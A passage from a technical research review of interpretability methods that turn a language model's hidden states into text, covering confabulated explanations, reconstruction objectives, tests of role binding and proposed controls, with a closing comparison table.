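Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often contain false claims about the text the model read. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

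Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Of the claims that a judge model could check, 76–93% were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. When they retrained autoencoders themselves on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This conflicts with the flat rate of false claims on Claude, though the models and the judges were different.

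In one of their examples, the explanation preserved the relation but not the identity, the reverse of a token lens's usual failure. The source text gives the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly described a text about someone's real name, but supplied three invented names.

An explanation that accurately reports a hidden state can still be judged false against the source text, because the state can contain associations or expectations that the text never mentions. This may account for some of the unsupported claims, but it hardly explains three wrong names in place of one that the model had just read.

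The training objective doesn't penalise such errors directly. Lek and colleagues also show that it can fail to reward true statements. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly places it on the horizontal axis. That rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. A reconstructor that must return one vector can therefore do no better with the explanation than without it.

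Their alternative rewards explanations that help a model remove random noise from a corrupted copy of the hidden state, a task where ruling out half the possibilities does help. It lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, and the explanations were similarly useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 training steps. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only other test with worse results was detecting artificially injected concepts. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

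The rates above are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Researchers mostly want claims about the model's own reasoning, and nobody knows how often those are false.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out a hidden state and still wrongly describe what the state does.

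Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations better matched a hidden state. When the other explanation came from a different conversation, the reconstructor chose the correct one in all 320 comparisons. When the other explanation was a copy with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, which is consistent with guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

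Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's explanation as the true one, although it probably contained false claims too, which could make the comparison noisier. The result still suggests why an autoencoder may get roles wrong. Swapping two roles changes one claim but not the topic. If the swap hardly changes the reconstructor's error, training gives the verbalizer little reason to get the roles right.

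Lek and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to measuring roles. They matched each text with a similar one and asked a question whose answer differs between the two. For example, the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice for "Alice lent Bob a book" and Bob for "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to answer from the explanation alone, so an explanation that covered only the lending of a book would not help.

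Late in training, the correct explanation raised the judge's typical probability for the right answer from 50% to between 68% and 82%, depending on the model. The explanation of the partner text lowered it by more than the correct one raised it. The explanations therefore carry details beyond the topic. But the 658 pairs are texts with similar wording, and many of their questions concern facts, tense or sentiment, so the scores don't measure roles separately.

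### Asking the hidden state a question

An activation oracle is a decoder that takes a hidden state in its prompt and answers a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such decoders in *Activation Oracles* (2025) and tested them on material far from their training data. In one test, the oracle revealed a secret word, such as "tree", that a model had learned to hint at without ever saying. Adding more varied training data consistently improved performance.

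Questions help when the researcher knows what to look for, but they also give the decoder a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering decoder and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one of these decoders invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A question like "Who is deceiving the user?" is worse, because it presupposes that someone is.

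### Structure from the state or from the decoder

Of these methods, only autoencoders have been tested on something close to the question of roles, and no method has passed a clean test. Four controls would show where the structure comes from.

The decoder should read the states at the end of role-swapped sentences, such as "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor". Passive versions, such as "The nurse was thanked by the doctor", separate the roles from noun order. A judge that sees only the decoder's text then chooses between the two meanings. A decoder that always writes the more plausible version will be right exactly half the time, because each version is correct for half the sentences. With 200 different noun-and-verb combinations, the margin of error near 50% is about 7 percentage points.

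**Shuffled hidden states.** The decoder receives a state from another text while the question stays the same. If the answer doesn't change, it didn't come from the state. The other text should be the role-swapped partner, because using an unrelated text only tests whether the decoder reads the topic. In a related check on their method for phrases, Gong and colleagues keep the list of candidate phrases fixed, exchange the hidden states and see whether the ranking changes to match the new state.

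*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, a decoder did as well from the original text as from the hidden states. Success on those tasks therefore can't show that the decoder reads anything private to the model. By contrast, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period from a text, using 32 wordings of each question, and found that the model was more accurate with the autoencoder's descriptions than with the text for almost every wording.

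To test roles with a causal edit, the researcher swaps two roles in an explanation, converts both versions to vectors and adds the difference to the hidden state. If the model then changes its answer to "Who thanked someone?", the text corresponds to something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rabbit edit did not swap two participants, and neither did their edit that changed "reward" to "penalty".

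A change in the answer after an edit does not by itself show that the edit changed the represented roles. In steering experiments by Dawlah and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B-IT, pushing a noun's state along its role direction shifted their measure of binding by 0.18, but pushing equally hard along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence shifted it by 0.22. Role-swapping experiments therefore need a control edit that exchanges the roles of two people who aren't in the sentence.

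Autoencoders and the oracle lens need one further check, because their text may be useful only to the reconstructor trained with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the original reconstructor's scores with those of an independent one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly when they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, so a private code looks unlikely so far.

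A decoder could also fail these controls because it reads from the wrong place. Most decoders read one state, but a word's role can be spread over several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing's improved autoencoder reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. The summary helped it identify the historical period of a text and made little difference elsewhere, but Bazzani and Mossing didn't test whether it helps with roles.

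### Which method reads what

The four cases in the table are a familiar name, a compound such as "hot dog", a noun's role in a sentence, and quantifier scope. "Phrase decoders" covers the oracle lens, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles. "Untested" means no experiment discussed so far has tried that case.

| Method | Assumes | Needs | Name | Compound | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
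| Logit and Jacobian lens | a one-token name, one direction, one position | no labels; the Jacobian lens needs sample text | good if the name is one token | weak; often fragments or function words | near chance (57–59%) | untested |
| Contrastive readout | tokens that name the difference | a closely matched pair of prompts | good for people the model knows | clear in Phi-2, weak in Qwen2.5-1.5B | untested | untested |
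| Linear probe | one direction for the property | labelled hidden states | good | separated food from animal in three models, on one phrase | 98–99% on familiar noun pairs, fails on new ones | untested |
| Sparse autoencoder | one recurring direction per concept | many hidden states, then labels for features | good for common names | possible, but a feature may only mark words that occur together | worked on a small closed set; rare pairs are likely to be missing | untested |
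| Template lens | a word list fixed in advance | a few hundred runs per word | good at any length | good for long words; "hot dog" untested | untested | untested |
| Phrase decoders | wording that comes from the state | one or two further trained models | theme often right, exact name often wrong | promising examples, no success rate | partial; no clean role-swap test | untested |
| Tensor-product fits | the right words and roles, chosen by the researcher | sentences with known structure, and training | good | untested | 90% of edits succeeded in GPT-OSS | untested |
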